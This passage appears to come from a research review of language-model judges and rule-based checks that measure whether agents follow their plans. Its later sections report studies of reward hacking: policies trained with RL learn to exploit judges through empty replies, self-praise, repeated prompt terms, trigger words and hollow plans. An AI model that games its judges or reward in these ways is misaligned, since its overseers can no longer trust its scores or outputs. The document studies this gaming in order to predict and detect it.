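o4-mini caught planted errors more often in near-copies of the correct steps than in moderate rewrites. This counts against the simple explanation that judges respond only to surface overlap, since near-copies should then have fooled it most often.

The evidence is limited. There were only 37 moderate rewrites, and o4-mini missed seven of them. The similarity score also compares the damaged step with the original step, which the judge never saw in the same run. The score does not measure how many words the damaged step shares with the text the judge read, so the result is compatible with the earlier finding that planted query words mislead some relevance judges.

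The share of mathematical symbols was a better predictor, averaging 0.235 in the steps that o4-mini caught and 0.139 in those it missed. Procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were more common in the missed steps. This may be a problem for adherence judges, because plans are mostly procedural prose with few formulas to check.

### Solutions with missing steps

In the completeness test, the judge reads the problem and the shortened solution and gives a score from 0 to 4. A 4 means all the reasoning is present, a 3 means most of it is, and a 2 means several important steps are missing. GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, but for those it had the original solution and a list of the removed steps.

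| Middle steps removed | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges' average scores are still around 3. That is generous, but a reader could defend it in some cases because much of the solution may remain. For example, a 13-step solution has eight middle steps, and the program removes six of them, leaving seven of the 13 steps. Random deletion also makes the right score less certain, because it may remove the key idea from one solution and routine arithmetic from another.

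GPT-4.1's double role is a concern, but it does not seem to have given it an advantage, since o4-mini's average scores were closer to the references at every level. A more serious problem is that the references did not come from people. A grader with a list of deletions may score a solution lower than a careful reader without the list would, so part of the gap between the judges' scores and the references may come from the list rather than the judges' leniency.

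The judges' scores fall by only 0.6 to 0.9 points between the first and last rows, although the number of steps missing from a typical solution rises from one to six. This part of the result does not depend on the references. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave the top score to 95.1% of the solutions with the fewest deletions, another instance of the saturation problem. Mittal and Arike suggest a finer scale.

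### Why missing steps are hard to detect

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, report the same weakness in models reviewing answer sets. The models detected planted extra items six to seven times more often than planted omissions. They explain that an omission leaves the reviewer no written item to challenge.

Judges may also fill gaps in the reasoning themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a derivation that left out a rule it needed. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) saw a judge invent a justification missing from an olympiad proof and then accept the proof.

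In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from solutions to grade-school problems. Four open models with up to 26 billion parameters accepted 78–99% of these solutions and flagged at most 3.3% of intact ones. But Madiraju asked the models whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, so accepting a solution is defensible if the missing step is easy to infer.

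A judge that does well overall can still be weak on omissions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a good answer and one with a planted flaw. On a set of harder cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 89.7%, but when the flaw was an omission it chose correctly only 59.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Newer judges and other prompts

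The strongest recent result on locating errors comes from *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 identified the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed mathematics solutions. It wrongly flagged 3% of 100 correct solutions, compared with 40–55% for the judges in C2-Faith. The tests are not equivalent, because the errors were natural rather than planted and Opus 5.5 received a reference solution and the correct answer. An adherence judge would not get the same help, because it has no reference plan.

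Newer judges did much worse on long records of research agents' work. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in such records, and people checked each one. A judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher than the damaged version. The best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning errors and 54.5% for errors in tool use. Claude Opus 4.7 got 19.3% on reasoning errors. Ties count as failures, so a judge that always gave the same score would get 0%, and coarse scoring may explain part of the low success rates. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it scored single steps instead of whole records.

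The judge's performance also depends on the prompt. Mittal and Arike used one prompt per task and acknowledge that better prompts might remove some of the failures. Naik and colleagues support this with an automated search that found 12 prompts that together let GPT-OSS-120B identify 137 of 140 errors in flawed proofs. One prompt instructed the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial, so the judge's habit of filling gaps helped it find them. But when these prompts were used alone, the judge also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

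### When planted damage is too easy or too artificial

A planted error is useful only if it resembles a real one. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for faults planted in agents' records. The fault must correspond to a documented kind of failure, and a simple program must not be able to find it from traces of the editing. Records with and without planted faults must be otherwise comparable, the labels must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Neither of the paper's own two sets of planted faults met all five conditions. In one set, the edit left a mark that a simple program detected perfectly.

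C2-Faith's error test has reliable labels because the program records which step it replaced. The errors are less realistic, since the later steps still build on the original step. A judge reading the full solution may find the error because it conflicts with those later steps. A solver who makes a real mistake usually carries it forward, and TraceLift's damaged mathematics traces imitate this.

Mittal and Arike also rely on the editing prompt and the judges' results as evidence that the edits break the logic. All three judges caught 79.8% of the planted errors, which suggests that most are real. But some of the remaining edits could be harmless, and a judge would be right to accept those.

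### Plans that name a strategy without carrying it out

C2-Faith tests judges on solutions rather than plans, so it applies to plan adherence only by analogy. Suppose the preplan for 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 is to factor, treat each factor as a line of solutions, and count any shared point once. The plan reads: "Apply the factoring strategy. Find the integer solutions in the range. Count them." This plan names the strategy but has no step that treats the factors separately or deals with the shared point. A judge that fills gaps could supply both missing steps and give the plan a 5.

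The analogy is imperfect because a plan is supposed to leave out detail. An adherence judge should mark a plan down only for omitting something the preplan called for, not for routine arithmetic it leaves out.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to check this. It tested judges on notes of medical consultations from which a single fact had been removed. With false alarms capped at 10%, the best conventional scoring judge tested flagged only 8.3% of the notes with an omission. A judge given a reasoning budget and told to list the facts in the conversation, then check the note for each one, flagged 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. This is a large improvement, but the judge still missed most omissions.

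Fox and colleagues' two better methods both failed when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. A plan that names its strategy but leaves out the steps is the same kind of case. An adherence judge should therefore list what the preplan recommends and, for each item, quote the step that carries it out. A mention of the strategy's name should not count.

Researchers could test such a judge with planted deletions. They would take plans that people agree follow their preplans and make two shortened versions of each. The first would omit a step that carries out part of the strategy but keep the sentence that names that part. The second would omit a routine step of similar length. A reliable judge's score should fall for the first version and stay about the same for the second.

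## Checking by rule whether an agent followed its plan

An agent that uses tools leaves a record of its actions, such as "take mug 1 from countertop 2". A program can compare this record with the agent's plan, so no language-model judge is needed. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* and applied it to three open models on four benchmarks: household tasks in ALFWorld, websites in Mind2Web and WebArena, and software bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

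In the runs that the program scored, the agent wrote a plan, which then became part of its prompt. It chose each action in response to the latest observation, and nothing forced it to follow the plan.

### Matching steps to actions

The program, which Oota and colleagues call a verifier, works in three stages:

1. It removes text that does not call for an action, such as explanations.
2. It looks for actions that match each remaining step, using rules written for each benchmark about the type of action and its target.
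3. It searches for a set of matches that keeps the steps in their planned order. The agent may take extra actions in between.

A run passes only if every step the program can score has a match in the right order. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a clean mug in a coffee machine.

| Step in the plan | Matching action |
|---|---|
| Go to countertop | go to countertop 1 |
| Take mug from countertop | take mug 1 from countertop 2 |
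| Go to sink | go to sinkbasin 1 |
| Clean mug | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 |
| Go to coffeemachine | go to coffeemachine 1 |
| Put mug in coffeemachine | move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1 |

The agent also went to a second countertop, which the verifier allows. This run passes only if the rules treat "sink" as "sinkbasin" and "put" as "move". Writing such rules is manageable because ALFWorld accepts only a few kinds of action.

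The verifier skips steps with no executable action, so a plan that is mostly general advice has few steps that can fail. If developers used the verifier as a reward, a policy could score higher by writing short or vague plans, much as it could with PPC's judge.

### Longer plans fail more often

The table gives the share of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
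|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B followed 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps, 4.8% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. Some of the categories for the longest plans contain few examples.

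Part of this decline is expected, because one missing step fails the whole plan. If each step is matched independently with probability p, a plan with n steps passes with probability pⁿ. Gemma's result for four or five steps implies a p of about 0.86, which would give pass rates of about 36% for six or seven steps and 25% for nine. Its actual pass rates are far lower, so something else must also change as plans get longer.

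The type of plan may be one reason. Gemma's flat, step-by-step plans averaged 4.3 steps and passed 49.4% of the time. Its hierarchical plans, which split the task into subgoals and then into smaller steps, averaged 10.0 steps and passed 0.8% of the time. Harder tasks may also need longer plans.

### How the verifier compares with people and with a judge

Two people read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and decided whether each had kept the plan's structure. They agreed on 71, for a kappa of only 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other.

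The verifier agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but that is a low standard. Oota and colleagues suggest that the similar agreement values are evidence against a systematic bias in the verifier. However, a verifier stricter than both people could produce the same values. A program always gives the same verdict on the same record, but that verdict can be wrong.

Oota and colleagues also wrote a prompt for a language-model judge that scores adherence from 0 to 3. The judge must break the plan into steps and count a step as done only if actions or observations support it. But the adherence results they report are shares of completed steps, and they come from agents with special executors that hand the model the steps in a set order. The verifier scored only agents without such executors, so these results can't be used to compare the two measures on the same runs.

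The measured rate of plan adherence depends heavily on how strict the pass mark is. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 81% of the steps in its hierarchical plans but finished the whole plan in only 37% of tasks. A judge that gives a 2 for following most of the plan would differ from an all-or-nothing verifier on many of these runs, even if neither made a mistake. Running the judge on the 100 runs that people labeled would be an easy way to compare the two.

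### Scoring phases of work

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) used broader categories in *From Plan to Action*. They analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs, across four language models. The plan came from the system's prompt and had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

A program assigns each action to a phase. Writing a new test counts as reproduction before the first change to the code and as validation afterward. Let P be the set of planned phases, A the set of phases that occur in the run, and L the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the planned order. Then

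$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|P|} \qquad \text{order} = \frac{L}{|P|} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|P|}{|P \cup A|}$$

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

An agent that reproduces the bug before looking for the relevant code, but otherwise follows the plan, has an order score of 0.75 and a compliance score of 0.91. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order, so its compliance score is 0.63. A missing phase lowers the compliance score twice, because it reduces coverage and also counts as out of order.

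Two people labeled 320 actions without seeing the program's labels. Their labels and the program's agreed almost perfectly, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.99. Deciding whether an action edits code is much easier than deciding whether a whole run kept to its plan. The agreement validates the labels, but it does not show that the compliance formula measures what matters.

### Rules about order and time

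Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, express procedures in a form of temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen before, after or throughout something else. One of their rules is that every search must eventually be followed by a citation:

$$G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$$

G means "at every point in the run", the arrow means "if this happens, then", and F means "now or at some later point". The sequence search, read, cite satisfies the rule, but search, cite, search violates it because no citation follows the second search.

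A program can confirm that an agent broke a rule requiring a citation only when the run ends, since the agent might still add one. It can detect other violations immediately, such as a call to a forbidden tool, and block the action before it happens.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}$$

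An agent that breaks one rule out of many therefore keeps most of its score, whereas Oota and colleagues' verifier fails the whole run if a single step is missing.

### Does following a plan more closely help?

Liu and colleagues ran the coding agent under eight conditions. One used the standard plan and another used no plan. Two removed either the reproduction or the validation phase, and two added either regression tests or a summary. Another moved patching before reproduction, and the last reminded the agent of the plan every five steps.

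The no-plan condition removes the plan to test how much a model's behavior depends on it. Devstral-small, which followed the standard plan closely, mostly went through the same phases without it and fixed only slightly fewer bugs. The two DeepSeek models followed the plan less closely, but removing it changed their behavior more and lowered their success more. A model can therefore follow a plan closely without depending on it much, because it may already work that way.

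Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had higher compliance in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones. The difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini had slightly higher compliance in unsuccessful runs, but not significantly. It often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so bug difficulty affected both its compliance and its success.

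Removing a phase from the plan hurt more overall than removing the whole plan. This seems to be partly because the models followed the incomplete plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. GPT-5 mini also did much worse without the validation phase, which normally helped it catch and correct bad patches.

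Some of the harm attributed to bad plans in the overall comparison may come from DeepSeek-R1's sensitivity to changes in its prompt. The model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 of its 497 runs without the reproduction phase, and in 413 runs when the only change was an added summary at the end.

Even a sensible plan can stop a model from fixing a bug. Without a plan, each of the four models fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had not fixed with the standard plan. After Liu and colleagues excluded bugs with inconsistent results across repeated runs, between 4 and 16 remained per model. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the bug's solution in training.

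Reminders raised success for all four models but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. They may keep an agent focused on its task in a way that the compliance score does not measure.

Elkoussy and Perez tested enforcement more directly, using a program that blocked actions that broke a rule and warned the agent. The agent could override the warning by immediately repeating the action. The tasks used simple arithmetic tools, and each required a specific procedure.

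| Model | Compliance without and with blocking | Correct answers without and with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 → 0.96 | 51% → 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 → 0.87 | 56% → 79% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 → 0.72 | 33% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 → 0.82 | 94% → 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 83% → 77% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 → 0.90 | 99% → 84% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 → 0.83 | 43% → 40% |

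Accuracy rose by about two points on average, with large gains for two models and losses for the other five. Three of those five also became more compliant. This shows that compliance scores can rise while answers get worse, but it does not prove that compliance caused the losses, because the interruptions themselves may have caused some of them.

Oota and colleagues' results with special executors also suggest that flexibility matters. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 48% of tasks with a plan in its prompt. An executor that went through a fixed plan in order raised this to 56%, and one that tried several plans and chose the best attempt raised it to 92%. Extra attempts explain only part of the difference, since choosing the best of three runs without a plan reached 53%. Even the fixed-plan executor's prompt describes each step as a hint that the model should ignore if the task needs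 something else.

Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as "a process-level signal rather than a maximized objective", and the evidence supports this. Rewarding adherence makes sense when the plan is good and the agent tends to lose track of it, but it does harm when the plan is wrong.

### How each method treats a justified change of plan

If the agent in the mug task finds the mug already in the sink, it should skip the countertop, but the methods differ in how they treat this kind of change.

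| Method | Standard of comparison | Effect of a justified change |
|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues' verifier | The plan as first written | One skipped step fails the run |
| Oota and colleagues' judge | The current plan | No penalty for a valid, explicit revision |
| Agent GPA's judge | The plan in the log | No penalty if the agent explains the change and attributes it to outside events |
| Liu and colleagues' phases | The plan in the prompt | A skipped phase lowers the score, but changes within a phase do not |
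| Elkoussy and Perez' rules | Rules fixed before the run | The score falls unless a rule allows the exception |

Penalizing every change of plan teaches an agent to continue with a plan that no longer fits. But if a rule accepts every revision, the agent can announce one just before doing what it was going to do anyway, as a policy could in the later stages of PilotRL.

Judges need to tell good reasons for revising a plan from excuses, which requires some assessment of the plan's quality. Developers could require each revision to cite an observation from the log. A program could confirm that the observation exists, but a judge would still have to decide whether it justifies the change.

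### Training with rules as the reward

Elkoussy and Perez used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 300 short tasks, with the reward

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.25\,e^{-d}$$

Here d measures how much editing it would take to turn the agent's sequence of tool calls into a reference sequence. A program generated both the reference sequence and the rules for each task.

| Test | Compliance before and after | Correct answers before and after |
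|---|---|---|
| New numbers in familiar procedures | 0.56 → 0.85 | 5% → 68% |
| Procedures not used in training | 0.63 → 0.80 | 8% → 46% |
| Familiar procedures with renamed tools | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23% → 62% |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13% → 57% |

The gains on renamed tools and new procedures suggest that the model learned more than a fixed list of tool names. But the results do not show how much the compliance score contributed, because the gains are measured against the untrained model and half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to the reference.

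One procedure, with two small nested loops, got much worse after training. Correct answers fell from six out of seven to one out of seven, and compliance fell from 0.96 to 0.56. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had satisfied loose rules with very short runs that never executed the loops. That could account for its high compliance, but not for how it got six exact answers right.

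A rule-based reward gives the same run the same score every time, so it avoids one source of noise that GRPO can magnify. The rules can still contain errors, though, and a policy can learn to exploit them. A program can generate rules for synthetic tasks, but if the policy writes its own plan, every rollout would need new rules.

### A rule and a judge on the same answers

Elkoussy and Perez also compared a rule with a language-model judge on the same runs, although the question was grounding rather than plan adherence. Agents had to find where a function or class was defined in a software project. The rule requires every file path, function name and other identifier in the answer to have appeared in a file that the agent opened:

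$$\forall e \in \text{ent}(a),\ e \in \text{out}(\tau)$$

Every entity e named in the answer a must also appear in the tool outputs from the run τ. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked whether the same record supported every factual claim in the answer.

They agreed on 77.6% of runs, but kappa was only 0.09. The rule classified 20.9% of answers as grounded and the judge 6.4%. If these percentages all cover the same runs, they imply the following shares:

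| | Judge: grounded | Judge: not grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: grounded | 2.5% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Rule: not grounded | 3.9% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

Most of the agreement between the rule and the judge comes from answers that both rejected. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. The table contradicts this, because about three in five of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule.

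Both methods could be wrong in these cases. The rule accepts "I don't know" because it contains no names to check, so a policy trained on this rule alone could earn full reward by refusing to answer. The rule can also be too strict, since a single unmatched name fails an otherwise well-supported answer. The low kappa shows that the rule and the judge measure different things, but determining which is more accurate would require human labels for these runs.

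### Strategies that leave no recognizable action

Rules work best when following an instruction leaves a visible trace. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. They turned individual instructions into scripts that check the agents' code changes. They excluded instructions they could not check this way, so their results apply only to instructions that leave evidence in the code. Agents followed the remaining instructions more often than not, but almost never followed some of them.

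A mathematical strategy may leave very little evidence in the solution that a rule can check. To test whether a solver factored 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, a program could search the solution for (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y) and confirm that it expands to the original expression. But a solver who uses the discriminant can write the same product after finding x = 3y/4 and x = −2y/3, so the program can't tell from the product which method the solver used.

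The plan is harder to check because it comes before any calculation, so it may contain no formula to test or action to match. Searching it for the word "factor" would bring back the problem of surface overlap. Developers still need a person or a language model to judge whether such a plan carries out its preplan.

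## Predicting which flaws in a judge a trained model will exploit

Any language model that judges plans will accept some that it should reject. Tests with planted words or deleted steps can reveal such flaws, but they do not show which ones a policy will exploit. GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the policy has sampled, so a flaw matters in training only if the policy already produces the text that triggers it and the judge accepts that text. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) turns this idea into a formula that predicts, before training starts, which flaw a policy will exploit first.

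Some judges that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer accept replies that contain neither a solution nor an answer. A judge's overall accuracy does not explain whether a policy trained against it will learn to exploit this flaw. In earlier work, a policy learned to exploit a fairly accurate judge with such replies, while a policy trained against a less accurate judge did not, even though that judge had often accepted them in tests.

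### Exposure

A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded responses it should collect in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. The table compares two patterns in a step with 256 responses.

| | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
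|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 2% | 61% | 3.1 |
| Pattern B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |

Pattern B fools the judge more often, but pattern A yields rewards more than twice as fast. In the main runs, policies never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. The numbers in the table are close to those of two later runs, and in both, the policy first exploited the pattern that resembled A.

### Testing the prediction with seeded patterns

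The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never wrote empty replies by itself. Lyu and colleagues found 19 in 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. To make them more common, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with examples from 14 families of empty replies. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data, and the shares rotated across three starting policies. This changed how often the policy produced replies from each family without changing the rate at which the judge accepted them.

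Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem. The judge's yes-or-no verdict was the only reward. Four judges each graded runs on both hard and easy problems, and three others graded runs on hard problems only. Hard problems were those the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. Three control runs used a policy without planted patterns.

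The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 main runs. Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, and ran six more with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The table gives the number of runs in which each measure correctly identified the first exploited pattern.

| Runs | With exploitation | Exposure | Acceptance rate alone | Frequency alone |
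|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The runs with two patterns are a strong test because the researchers chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures and recorded their predictions before training. These runs also partly answer the objection that the main runs were unrealistic because planted replies made up about a quarter of their fine-tuning data.

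Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate alone. The judge's overall accuracy ranked them correctly only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Policies exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept some of the empty replies.

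The threshold of 1.92 is specific to this setup. Policies received between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before exploitation began, so the length of training also matters. The 12 runs also started from only three policies, all made from the same small model.

Exposure predicts later exploitation less accurately, because the policy changes during training. In six runs, the policy exploited a second pattern after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. In three of these runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

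### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. GRPO's group normalization probably explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The formula divides by G − 1 when calculating the standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 19–23% of responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

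Rejected responses matter as well. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the typical response in its group. Apart from a constant factor, its average advantage is

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For pattern A, with f = 0.61, this is about 0.98 on hard problems (q = 0.21) and about −0.06 on easy problems (q = 0.64). Training therefore makes the pattern slightly less common on easy problems, because an honest attempt earns the reward more reliably than the trick does. This would explain why patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never spread on easy problems. Difficulty may not be the only cause, since the hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions.

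### Flaws that reward a word

An empty reply contains no solution, but a plan that repeats its preplan's terms can still lead to a correct solution. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied a flaw closer to the second case. Their program graded decimal sums correctly, except that it also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy put it before mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy leveled off below what normal training achieved. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy wrote code and made up the result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

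To explain the difference, the researchers calculated the average advantage that outputs with the trigger would have had under a perfect grader:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^{*}$$

S is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is an output's advantage under the perfect grader. In tests with many three-token phrases, common triggers tended to cause a collapse when C was negative and a plateau when C was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C faded away. A pattern's frequency therefore affects whether it spreads, and its association with good work affects how much damage it does. The collapse of PL-Search fits the case of a common trigger with a negative C, since copied sub-questions left little room for useful reasoning.

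### Reward hacking with biased rubric judges

Many training methods use a judge that scores responses with a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where r_true is the response's true quality, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B while true quality stays flat or falls. With an ordinary judge, researchers see only J. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added a known bias to a normal judge's score, as a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a particular feature, and tracked the two parts separately.

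They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following and medical tasks. The four biases favored specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a rigid output format. Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of task and bias. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the favored feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses.

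| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier for features that were correlated with good work. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. Two runs showed no hacking, which they attribute to the feature being rare. This fits the idea of exposure.

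The damage could be large. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, before training. Training without a bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searched the training logs for signs of hacking without being told which bias they had added. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the actual start in five runs, but 82 steps off in the run with the format bias. Monitors that read outputs one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

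Similar behavior occurs without planted biases. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict what a computer system would return after an agent's action, and a judge scored the predictions from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The model learned to praise its own output and repeat key terms from the judge's prompt.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 cases in which a training judge had credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 21.1% of them, the training judge had accepted text that was on topic but did not make the required point. A judge with this flaw could credit a plan that names factoring but uses the discriminant. In another 32.9%, the response met only part of a requirement with several parts, as a plan could if it factors but leaves out the shared point.

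### Applying exposure to plan adherence

No known study has measured the exposure of flaws in an adherence judge, so what follows is an inference. A hollow plan repeats the preplan's vocabulary but uses a different method. A PPC policy can learn this wording without extra seeding, because its fine-tuning examples already contain plans that refer to their preplans. The exposure of hollow plans then depends on how often the policy switches methods and how often the judge misses the switch.

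As a made-up example, suppose 95% of the starting policy's plans repeat the preplan's terms, but 10% of those use a different method from the preplan's. A training step with 256 plans then contains about 24 of these hollow plans. If the judge gives 40% of them a high score, the exposure is about 10 highly scored hollow plans per step. If it gives only 5% of them a high score, the exposure is about 1.2.

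GRPO compares each plan with the others in its group, so the adherence reward favors hollow plans only if they score higher than faithful ones. If hollow plans average 4.2 and faithful ones 4.6, the reward still favors the faithful plans, even though the judge scores the hollow ones much too high. Hollow plans could score higher if, for example, the judge gives a bonus for repeating the preplan's terms and the faithful plans describe the same strategy in new words. If every plan repeats the terms, the bonus cancels out.

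Hollow plans can also spread when the policy solves a problem more reliably with its usual method, because the reward for correct answers then favors that method whatever the preplan recommends. A strict judge would counter this by withholding the adherence reward, but one that accepts hollow plans would let the policy earn that reward while still using its usual method.

The judge in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues gave the whole reward as a yes or no, while PPC's adherence judge gives a graded score worth at most 0.1. A PPC policy that stopped solving problems would lose far more reward than it could gain from this judge. The policy would more likely keep solving problems while its preplans had little influence on its plans.

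The effect of difficulty could also reverse, because PPC's adherence score has the most influence on problems the policy always solves. For these reasons, the threshold of 1.92 should not be carried over to PPC.

### Auditing a judge before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested whether an audit could predict harm from a judge that scores explanations. In each explanation, the policy had to name the features that determined whether an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Another program could calculate those features, so the researchers could train the policy on a flawed score while recording the exact one.

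Selection error is the probability that a scoring method prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. One method checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, and its selection error before training was 0.21. In two training runs with this method, the policy learned to name more features, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 in one and 0.639 in the other. Training with the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

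A language-model judge had a selection error of 0.09, and the policy trained with it reached 0.865. The researchers had expected the policy to hack the judge, because the judge's scores for the policy's explanations were too high at the start. This single run suggests that how a judge ranks explanations matters more than whether it scores them too high. The audit also predicted the direction of harm better than its size. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models, the flawed check still lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, but by much less.

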